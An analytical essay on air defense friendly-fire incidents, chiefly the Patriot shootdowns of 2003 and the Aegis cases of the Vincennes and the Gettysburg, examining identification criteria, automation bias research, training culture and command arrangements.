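The broad criteria put four more friendly aircraft at risk whatever the enemy does, but they catch 28 more of every 100 missiles. If a missed missile is as bad as a wrongly matched friendly aircraft, the broad criteria do more good than harm once the enemy fires more than about 14 missiles (4 ÷ 0.28). If a missed missile is three times as bad, the threshold is about five. If the enemy has no such missiles, every match is a mistake and the broad criteria have no benefit.

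No public source explains why the designers chose broad criteria, but the danger of missing a missile may be one reason. A battery has one radar, and a single missed missile could destroy it, kill soldiers and leave everything the battery protects open to attack. The designers also couldn't know where each battery would fight. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) lists Germany, Saudi Arabia, Japan, Israel and Taiwan among Patriot's foreign buyers, and they do not all face the same enemies. Broad criteria are a sensible starting point for a system that may be used anywhere, but they are harder to justify once an army knows which country it is about to fight.

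The RAF Board's advice might have avoided much of the trade-off. The narrow criteria in the table miss many of the enemy's missiles. But if intelligence officers know that the enemy has only one type of missile, programmers can fit the limits closely around that type. The criteria might then catch 98 percent of the missiles and still match only one friendly approach in 20,000.

The intelligence could still be wrong. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has 20 missiles of an unexpected type, all of which the fitted criteria would miss. That risk adds an average of two missed missiles under the fitted criteria, while the broad criteria would wrongly match four more friendly aircraft. The fitted criteria are therefore still the better choice unless missing a missile is more than about twice as bad as wrongly matching a friendly aircraft. The Board's advice is persuasive for Iraq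 in 2003, but it depends on how much confidence commanders have in their intelligence.

### Brittle limits

Even well-chosen limits would not remove the brittleness that Hawley saw in Patriot's logic, because a track that barely meets a criterion can get the same label as one that meets it easily. The Tornado seems to have been a marginal case, since the Board thought the computer would probably have reclassified it as its path changed.

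One remedy is to require a track to match the criteria continuously for a set time. If a descending jet matches for 30 seconds, a 40-second requirement would exclude it. But a missile at 900 m/s would cover 36 km in that time, so this remedy also reduces false alarms at the risk of more misses. Another remedy is to show the operator how close a track is to the limit. This takes less time, but it helps only if the operator knows what to do with a borderline track.

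Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) applies the lesson of the Tornado to classifiers that learn from data, where the source of a misclassification can be hidden in the training data or the model's internal weights. The comparison is reasonable, but an engineer could read Patriot's stored limits and tighten a particular one, while a trained model may have no single limit that corresponds to the mistake.

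### Better criteria or better data?

Some of these problems lay in the criteria themselves. Others would have defeated any criteria, because the information was wrong or never arrived.

| Problem | What better criteria could have done | What needed better data |
|---|---|---|
| Limits covered missiles from around the world | Fitted the limits to Iraq's known missiles | Little beyond existing intelligence |
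| Silence counted against friendly aircraft | Given it less weight | Working transponders, and Mode 1 codes in every battery |
| Return routes did not protect aircraft | Tested missile tracks against known routes | Corridors, and a link to send them to each battery |
| Patriot did not use the E-3's friendly report | Little | A way to match tracks from different sensors |
| Interference may have created a false track | Little, if the track moved like a missile | Less interference, or a check by another sensor |

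The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge-and-reply check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every kind of IFF failure. Either change might have prompted ZG710's crew to use the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

Ghost tracks are the hardest problem for the criteria. If Postol is right that a ghost can closely reproduce the height, speed and descent of a short-range missile, limits tight enough to exclude the ghost would exclude the missile too. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. Spacing the batteries farther apart, or keeping their radars from interfering with each other, would address the cause of the ghost tracks.

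Postol also identified a possible last safeguard in the interceptor, which should search for its target only within a limited area after launch. But he said two interceptors had changed course sharply to reach friendly jets. A smaller search area might have made an interceptor miss the F/A-18 even after the computer had fired at a ghost, but it would also give interceptors less room to correct their aim when a real missile was not quite where the radar had predicted.

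People involved with Patriot disagreed about the main fault. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, blamed the software. Raytheon's spokesman pointed to the Defense Science Board's finding that two of the main shortfalls, identification and awareness of the surrounding traffic, went beyond Patriot. Raytheon had an obvious interest in that explanation, but it fits the F/A-18 fairly well, since another aircraft had correctly reported the jet as friendly. It fits the Tornado less well, because criteria limited to Iraq's known missiles might have saved ZG710 even with a dead transponder and no link between the battery and its battalion.

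## Did the Patriot crews trust the system too much?

Patriot's criteria classified a friendly jet as a missile, but in Kuwait a soldier very probably still had to accept that classification before the battery fired. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, sent an e-mail asking how to make crews vigilant at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's director at the Army Research Laboratory forwarded him the message with three question marks added. Hawley replied that he knew what the general meant and that the shootdowns had not surprised him.

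### The Patriot Vigilance project

Vane complained that Patriot operators lacked vigilance, did not take in what their displays showed, and had an "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory's study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Through the summer and fall of 2004, its staff read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. According to Hawley, Vane wanted to know how the incidents had become almost inevitable for air defense, rather than have them dissected again, so the staff looked for causes that went back years before the war.

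The causal chain they described begins with Patriot's design. Engineers automated functions and left operators whatever the system could not handle, but paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's classification errors, but nobody tested whether they would. If the computer mislabels a hypothetical 20 friendly aircraft, two come under fire when operators catch 90 percent of the errors, and 18 when they catch 10 percent.

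A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and operator training and procedures never incorporated the test results. Crews could therefore continue to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Its apparent success against Scuds in 1991 strengthened that belief, and the units' culture came to emphasize "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

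Training did little to correct this. Crews practiced air battles by repeating fixed drills, much as they did for setting up their equipment, and commanders judged them on how well they performed those drills. A crew that mastered the drills could mistake this for being ready to fight. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the control trucks of batteries and battalions. Its board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

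The result was automation bias, meaning that operators monitored the system less carefully than they should have and did what it recommended. Hawley warns against blaming them, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. He later wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. In semi-automatic mode, for example, if the operator presses the button whenever the system recommends it, the only difference from automatic mode is the operator's reaction time.

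The explanation is plausible but hard to test. The staff started from two shootdowns and worked backwards to their causes, with no comparison group of crews who had trained differently, so they could not tell how much each cause contributed. Hawley was also not neutral, having argued against reliance on the automatic mode since 1992.

On the other hand, Hawley had made the argument in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the war. He gave the paper to the officer who led the Army's inquiry, and a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. A prediction is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, but the laboratory published the paper only in 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check what the first version said. Hawley claims only that researchers can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation.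 He says they are very weak at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be.

A lapse in vigilance from boredom is a poor explanation for the two shootdowns, because in both cases the operators noticed the track and went wrong afterward. The crew in Kuwait saw the missile symbol, challenged the track and made a decision. In Iraq, operators in several trucks were watching the track that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

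### What experiments have found

Automation bias takes two forms, errors of omission (missing what the aid misses) and errors of commission (following its wrong advice). Much of the research goes back to flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s. In one of the best known, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect and others with none. Students with the aid were more likely to miss events it failed to announce. They also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

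Accepting a false missile label is an error of commission, so the Tornado case resembles the second result. But the students could check an accurate instrument, while the crew in Kuwait received no transponder signal, had no data link and had very little else to show that the label was wrong.

More recent experiments have used military targets instead of cockpit tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified a target, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. Comparing the two answers shows whether a person relied on the adviser too much, by giving up a correct answer after wrong advice, or too little, by keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. Researchers call the second mistake algorithm aversion when the adviser is a machine.

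The results showed that people who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little and leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same pattern holds for weapons, a short course that teaches soldiers what a system can do, but not how it fails, could leave them at the most dangerous level of knowledge, where they are prone to over-rely on the system.

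Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. These cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier public sample.

The researchers think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and an all-American group may differ from a nine-country one for reasons unrelated to training. The cadets were answering a survey, not operating a weapon while believing that a missile was coming towards them. The study is a reason to doubt that future officers are unusually prone to trusting machines too much, but it is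 weak evidence about soldiers in 2003, whom the Army had taught to trust one particular machine.

An older finding, cited by Kahn and colleagues, may apply better to Patriot. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera reported that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels and no wrong ones (again an invented number) has little reason to check the next one. But an aid that is wrong 1.5 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting 200 in a row right. Across the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003, a 1.5 percent error rate would have meant 615 wrong labels.

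### Was the Tornado crew's trust unreasonable?

A crew can reasonably trust the system and still make a wrong decision, so a wrong decision alone does not prove automation bias. Proving it requires comparing the crew's choice with what a sensible person would have done with the same information.

Suppose the crew believes there is a chance *p* that the track is a missile. Let *M* be the harm if they hold fire and a missile hits, and *F* the harm if they shoot down a friendly aircraft. Firing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when *p* is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the crew should fire when they are more than 50 percent sure. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as letting a missile hit, they should be at least 91 percent sure.

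The Army had taught its crews that the system did not make this kind of mistake. A crew who believed that the system was right 99 percent of the time when it labeled a track as a missile (an invented figure) should have fired, even if they thought killing friendly forces was ten times as bad as losing the battery. If the Army had told them that half of these labels would be wrong in a sky full of coalition aircraft, the same crew, with the same values, should have held fire. The crews may therefore have reasoned soundly from a wrong estimate of the system's reliability, which the people who had the test results could have corrected.

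The verdict also depends on how much time the crew had. Hawley writes that they had less than ten seconds, while the RAF Board of Inquiry found that they had about one minute. The Board's figure is safer to rely on because it comes from the official investigation. Hawley may have been counting only the last part of the engagement, but he does not explain. Hardly anyone could have made a useful check in ten seconds, but the crew could at least have waited if they had a minute.

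Waiting might have prevented the shootdown, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the Board thought the computer would probably have reclassified it. If the crew had 60 seconds and needed the last 20 to launch and intercept, for example, they could have watched the track for 40 seconds and still taken the shot, though a first shot that late would leave no time for a second. Even a crew who trusted the system completely might have seen the label change if they had learned to fire as late as they safely could. This suggests that the habit of engaging early may have done as much harm as the habit of trusting the label.

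The automation bias diagnosis is right that the crew accepted a false label, but their decision looks reasonable given what they knew, and the excessive trust in the system was mostly the Army's.

### The F/A-18 and the wrong kind of remedy

The loss of the F/A-18 is harder to blame on trust. The operators probably did rely on the system somewhat too much before the launch, since they grew more confident as one battery after another reported the same missile. But they had already seen false tracks on their displays in Kuwait and knew the system could be wrong. In Hawley's account, the launch came from a mode error, in which the battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready without meaning to fire.

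Doubting the label might not have prevented that error, because a director who thought the track was probably false might still have wanted the launchers ready in case it was real. If Central Command's version is literally correct and somebody ordered the launch of two missiles, automation bias is a much better explanation. The table shows how the likely effect of two changes depends on what happened.

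| Change | Tornado | F/A-18, if the order was "ready" | F/A-18, if the order was to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators doubt the missile label | They might wait until the label changes | Launchers might stay on standby, but could still go to ready as a precaution | They would probably check the track first |
| Director knows the battery is in automatic mode | Little or no effect | Launchers would probably stay on standby | Little or no effect |

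Automation bias and mode errors need different remedies. Teaching crews to question labels works against automation bias. A mode error calls for a display that makes the mode obvious, an unambiguous order, or a system that requires confirmation before it fires at a waiting track.

In 2003, an attempt to fix one failing helped to cause another. Breaking Defense notes that the F/A-18 was lost after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. Keeping the launchers on standby gave commanders a second look, but it also meant that, in automatic mode, a routine order to get the launchers ready allowed the system to fire.

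Hawley says over-reliance on automation was a major contributor to Patriot's friendly-fire losses in general, but his account of the F/A-18 shootdown only partly supports this. It fits better with his complaint that the automatic mode gave people few chances to influence an engagement.

### Was the danger built in earlier?

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that investigators should look further back, because many military accidents originate in how armed forces buy software, years before a crew touches the equipment. Developers usually follow a waterfall model, in which they fix the requirements, then design, build and test the system before handing it over. By the time soldiers use it, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

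According to Ding, late feedback causes accidents by producing confusing controls, leaving hazards undiscovered because developers do not know how soldiers will really use the system, and making known faults hard to correct. Patriot had all three problems. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on one early Patriot interface could have changed the settings, but the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

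In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. In 2003 the most important known fault was that the system misclassified aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. Testers had found this fault, but the Army had neither corrected it nor warned its operators.

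Unlike automation bias, Ding's account explains why there was a wrong label for the crew to trust. He adds that earlier feedback could have led engineers to write targeting rules that crews could adapt to the local threat, which is close to what the RAF Board wanted.

Listening to soldiers sooner might not have been enough. Hawley found that Army testers relied heavily on questionnaires, and that operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know". A soldier who has never seen a false missile track will not ask for protection against one. Hawley also describes test results that pointed to the problem while there was still time before the war. Others on the program dismissed them as training issues that somebody could fix later, and for the most part nobody did. Army rules required a program manager to present a plan for correcting faulty equipment, but not faulty training.

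Ding's evidence for the alternative is also narrow. His one example of success is a flight-planning tool that the U.S. Air Force used during the 17-day evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Programmers at Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software organization, had worked closely with users to develop it, and they fixed an outage within 12 hours. But planning flights is different from identifying a missile in under a minute, and one short operation cannot show how a weapon would perform over 20 years.

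Ding also doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because the crews had so little time and information. This seems too pessimistic. The day after the F/A-18 was lost, Echo Battery's officers did not fire at 15 supposed ballistic missiles, although they had authority to shoot. The loss may have made them cautious, but if so, knowing about the system's mistakes does change what operators do.

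The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more fatalistic explanation. He used the term "normal accident" for one that a system's structure makes inevitable, because its many parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. The missile launch against the F/A-18 fits this description well. It resulted from a combination of the standby order, the automatic mode, the false or mislabeled track and the director's choice of words, each of which was manageable on its own. The people who could have spotted the combination were also in different trucks.

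The theory fits the Tornado accident much less well. Broad criteria, missing IFF codes and a known tendency to confuse aircraft with missiles were ordinary faults that people could have fixed one at a time, so calling such an accident inevitable would excuse too much. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so it is equally consistent with one mistaken engagement in 11 or one in 11,000.

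Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, but he also thinks good organizations can do better. He draws on research into "high-reliability organizations", such as air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where people handle dangerous technology with few serious accidents. These organizations let experts make decisions whatever their rank, learn from small failures and stay wary when everything seems to be going well. Hawley writes that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. For example, an organization that learned from small failures would have warned the batteries in Kuwait about the false tracks in Jordan.

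But a carrier crew launches and lands aircraft constantly and sees the result of each attempt. Patriot crews in Iraq had 11 engagements between them in a war that was over within weeks, so they had few chances to learn from real shots. Ding also objects that researchers mostly studied high reliability in settings such as non-combat flying, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. A missile crew that put safety first by always holding fire would provide no defense.

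### Is the Navy better at this?

Late feedback cannot easily explain why Patriot and Aegis have different records, since both were built in the same way. Ding shows that Aegis also came out of a waterfall process, in which the Navy's review of a requirements document could be a single meeting of a few hours. Montgomery recounts that in the late 1960s the Defense Department even studied whether to combine the Army and Navy projects that became Patriot and Aegis, but decided that a fully common system was impractical.

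In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the contrast between Patriot and Aegis to the services that operate them. They describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. In their view, training, certification, procedures and doctrine can build automation bias into an organization or help keep it out. Scharre, in *Army of None*, also credits the Navy's training and culture.

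A comparison with Aegis gives considerable support to the view that Patriot crews trusted their system too much. An Aegis captain approves the firing rules, the crew tests them with the missiles disabled, and an officer has to turn a key before anything can launch. These practices remind the captain and crew that the rules are their own and may be wrong. Patriot crews could not change the point values the system used to identify aircraft, and their superiors encouraged them to trust the result.

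But the services differ in much more than their habits. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita acknowledge that time pressure, workload, stress and task difficulty can reduce or worsen automation bias, but they leave these factors outside the scope of their paper. Several of these factors differ between Patriot and Aegis. The table draws mainly on Montgomery's comparison.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis in its usual role |
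|---|---|---|
| Setting | War, with missile attacks expected | Mostly peacetime patrols |
| Threats | Few types, known in advance | Many types, from any direction |
| Who decides | Junior personnel with limited experience | The captain, who is personally accountable |
| Consequence of a mistaken shot | Death of friendly aircrew | Possibly an international crisis |
| Operators' view of the system | Strong trust | Low confidence in automatic operation |

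The difference between peacetime and wartime could alone explain much of the contrast. On a peacetime patrol, an attack is unlikely and a mistaken shot could start a conflict, so a captain can keep the key turned off with little risk. A Patriot crew in 2003 faced real ballistic missiles, and doing the same would have endangered the people it was defending. If a captain expected a mass attack and left the key at green, the ship would operate much more like a Patriot battery.

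Training may not be the only source of the Navy's skepticism, since Montgomery traces some of the Aegis operators' low confidence to radar errors, which a turbulent atmosphere or a nearby coast can cause. If Lyell and Coiera are right, seeing frequent errors would protect a crew from automation bias whatever its instructors said. Patriot operators who saw few mistakes in their drills would not have had this protection.

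A short clean record would also prove little. If Aegis crews made mistakes at the same rate as Patriot crews in Iraq, which was two in 11 engagements, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 15 engagements without an error (0.82 to the power of 15). The Navy's record is not clean either. The cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, a month after the CSET paper came out.

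Some of the differences in the table are nevertheless organizational choices. Even in wartime, the Army could have put experienced people in the control trucks and given them the test results. The Navy holds a captain responsible for every shot partly because of the risks of its mission, but this is also a tradition that another service could copy. It is therefore reasonable to argue that training and culture mattered, though the comparison with Aegis can't show how much.

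A fairer comparison would keep the weapon and the war the same. The closest one in the public record is between two Patriot batteries on the night Lieutenant White died. Echo Battery's interceptors launched before anyone had checked the track, while Alpha Battery's officers checked first and did not fire on White's wingman. Better judgment may explain the difference, but Alpha's officers could use theirs only because their battery would not fire until they acted.

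## Do crews make fewer mistakes when they decide themselves?

Alpha Battery's officers made good use of their power to hold fire. Other crews with the same power have shot down airliners and their own side's jets, and some have died because they held fire when they should have shot. The public record is too thin to settle whether crews make fewer mistakes when they decide themselves, but it does show that when they decide wrongly, it is often because they received false information.

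### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled service to Dubai, was almost half an hour late. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

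The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had unusually good evidence. Aegis had recorded the track, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered and reported.

| | What the Aegis records showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily from take-off, past 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
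| IFF | A civil code | A military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a commercial airway | Suspiciously far from the airway's center line |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had set the IFF equipment to receive replies from a spot near the airfield, and that spot stayed fixed as the airliner flew on. A military aircraft at Bandar Abbas seems to have replied, and the crew attached its genuine reply to the airliner's track.

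Once somebody had called the track an F-14, other evidence began to fit. The crew knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July. One sailor reporting on the track kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, while the system recorded a climb. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to match what they expect. An officer did suggest the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged him. Another crew member looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it.

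Later analysts have offered a second explanation for the false reports that the airliner was descending. The cruiser *Vincennes* and a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had each given the airliner a track number. When the ships' computers merged the two tracks, they kept the frigate's number, and the cruiser's old number went to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. Anybody who asked about the old number would have received data on that aircraft instead of the airliner. This could explain part of the confusion, but it hardly explains the repeated reports from an operator who was supposed to be watching the airliner itself.

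The displays made both mistakes harder to catch. The large screens showed a track's position and heading, but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude on a smaller screen, remember it and compare it with the next reading. *Machine Failing* lists the *Vincennes* among the accidents in which choices during software development made the crew likely to fail.

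Lack of time is only a partial excuse. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing that the track might be a threat to deciding to fire, several times the 47 seconds available against the slower missile in the earlier time budget. He used some of that time well. He had told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he let the aircraft come much closer while his crew sent radio warnings. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Those on the civil distress frequency were addressed to an unidentified Iranian aircraft, and the pilots may not have realized that this meant them.

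The captain of the *Sides*, Commander David Carlson, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, its radar was silent, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He, too, considered that it might be a fighter. He reached a better decision without first identifying the aircraft correctly, though he was not in the middle of a gun battle.

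Automatic fire would have spared the airliner that Captain Rogers fired on only if the stored rule had used the radar's measurements and ignored the identity that people had given the track. The invented low-flyer rule from the Aegis examples required a track below 100 m and closing faster than 250 m/s, so it would not have engaged the airliner, which was more than 3,600 m up and flying at about 195 m/s. Under the other invented pair of statements, one labeling tracks "assumed hostile" and the other engaging any such track within 30 km, the system would have fired earlier than the captain did.

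### The Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, an Aegis crew again mistook aircraft for an attack. The cruiser *Gettysburg* was the air defense commander for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group, which was protecting shipping in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the investigation report, which the Navy released with many redactions a year later.

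The cruiser *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier's strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A ten-day group exercise had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refueling ships on the East Coast. The cruiser also took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond.

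CAPSS, an Indian defense research institute, reports that the ship also deployed with known problems in three systems: IFF, the Link 16 data link, and Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Each gave the crew a separate way to recognize a friendly jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the investigators' list of intermittent IFF faults: the display was out of date, it did not show replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted successor to Mode 4), and the equipment failed to match IFF data with the shared radar picture.

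The strikes began at about 5 p.m. Universal Time on 21 December. Link 16 failed an hour later and stayed down until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a U.S. official who said that, around the time of the shootdown, the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air. The threat was therefore real, which is easy to forget when one knows that the next tracks were friendly aircraft.

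As the last jets flew home, a new watch took over in the *Gettysburg*'s combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. A helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage. The carrier's radar aircraft, an E-2D, also had a radar fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. People aboard also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. When the jets appeared on the screens as unknown, the team took them for cruise missiles, and the captain ordered the shots.

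Not knowing about the fault may have mattered more than the fault itself. As with Patriot in 2003, a track's failure to answer IFF was strong evidence of a missile only if friendly jets nearly always answered, and operators who did not know that IFF was failing would overestimate that evidence. If an operator also believes that the jets are already on deck, almost any track that doesn't answer will look like a missile.

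Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its report, gives a more detailed explanation. Its author, Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that the system automatically challenges a target before any missile launch and blocks the launch if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. He says that software faults nobody had disclosed to the ship sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports inside the Aegis computer. One operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the radar coverage shrank, and another had recognized the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud.

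Eyer names no sources for most of this, so the details about individual operators need caution. The account of the software problems has better support. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but that can be true only in a narrow sense, since the investigators named the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances.

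### Who could have stopped the second shot?

The crew of the first Super Hornet watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit. Within about a minute of the first launch, the cruiser fired at a second jet. Its pilot lit the afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

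It is unclear whether anyone on the *Gettysburg* saved the second jet. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025), an Associated Press report, says the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, while The Washington Times says only that the missile deactivated. The aircrew saw its motor burn out and saw it explode in the water. These accounts may be compatible, because a crew can abort a missile in flight. But if the missile missed on its own, no one corrected the mistake and the second jet survived by luck.

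On the carrier, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation found that the admiral should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

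The admiral controlled the cruiser through what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate commander acts without asking and the superior watches and objects when necessary. A person aboard the *Gettysburg* decided to fire, but everyone above that person could only veto the decision. This is management by exception again, with a ship's captain in place of the computer. It has the same weakness as automatic mode, because a supervisor who is confused, distracted or a minute late will let the shot go ahead.

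The official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake). Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* adds that the investigators also criticized people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. That finding counts against the idea that Navy habits protect crews from automation bias. It also shows that operators can rely too much on a machine even when it has made no recommendation, as this crew did by trusting that a safeguard was working.

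Fatigue may have contributed, but there is little public evidence. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reports that crew fatigue may have played a role. Task & Purpose quotes a vaguer reference to "physiological and psychological factors" that may have reduced the watch team's understanding. The severe lack of sleep described in some coverage is from the investigation of a collision two months later and concerns the *Truman*'s captain and navigator.

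The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, although they accepted that earlier decisions beyond his control had constrained him. The Fogarty inquiry, by contrast, considered Captain Rogers's decision reasonable given the information he believed he had. In both cases, there was better information aboard the ship than the captain had. The verdicts differ partly because the Fogarty inquiry judged Rogers by what his crew told him, while the later investigators judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain by what his crew could have told him. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved that captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, so his departure is weak evidence that the Navy punished him.

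### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*, by Britzky, Regan and colleagues, quotes a Central Command statement from the same day saying Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said it was investigating the cause.

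Some later press accounts blame ground-based missiles and others a Kuwaiti fighter. The phrase "air defenses" could cover either, and a later CBS News report, *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, also mentions only Kuwaiti friendly fire. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, the case concerns a pilot's identification of other aircraft and has little to do with batteries. If a battery did, we would still need to know its engagement mode, which Central Command's statement did not mention.

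One wrong belief or bad setting could have caused the loss of all three jets, so there were not necessarily three separate misjudgments. Without investigation findings, we can conclude only that friendly fire on this scale can still happen to aircraft with modern identification equipment.

### Lost messages and ambiguous orders

Some mistaken shots begin with a communication failure. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

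Iran's official investigation found that the crew had moved their Tor, a mobile short-range missile system, without correctly realigning its compass, so the directions on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. At a hypothetical distance of 10 km, a 100-degree error would display an aircraft about 15 km from its true position (2 × 10 × sin 50°). An airliner climbing away from the airport could therefore seem to be coming from somewhere else. The operator took it for a cruise missile and tried to contact his superiors, but the message did not get through. According to the investigation, his orders required him to hold fire in that situation, but he launched two missiles.

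Canada, many of whose citizens and residents died, assembled its own forensic team, which found no evidence that the attack was premeditated but complained that Iran had not produced enough evidence to support its explanation. The misalignment is therefore plausible, but the account comes from the government whose forces fired. If the account is right, authority to engage was held at a higher level, as a cautious commander would want, but this did not prevent the attack because the link to that level failed and the launcher could still fire without the link.

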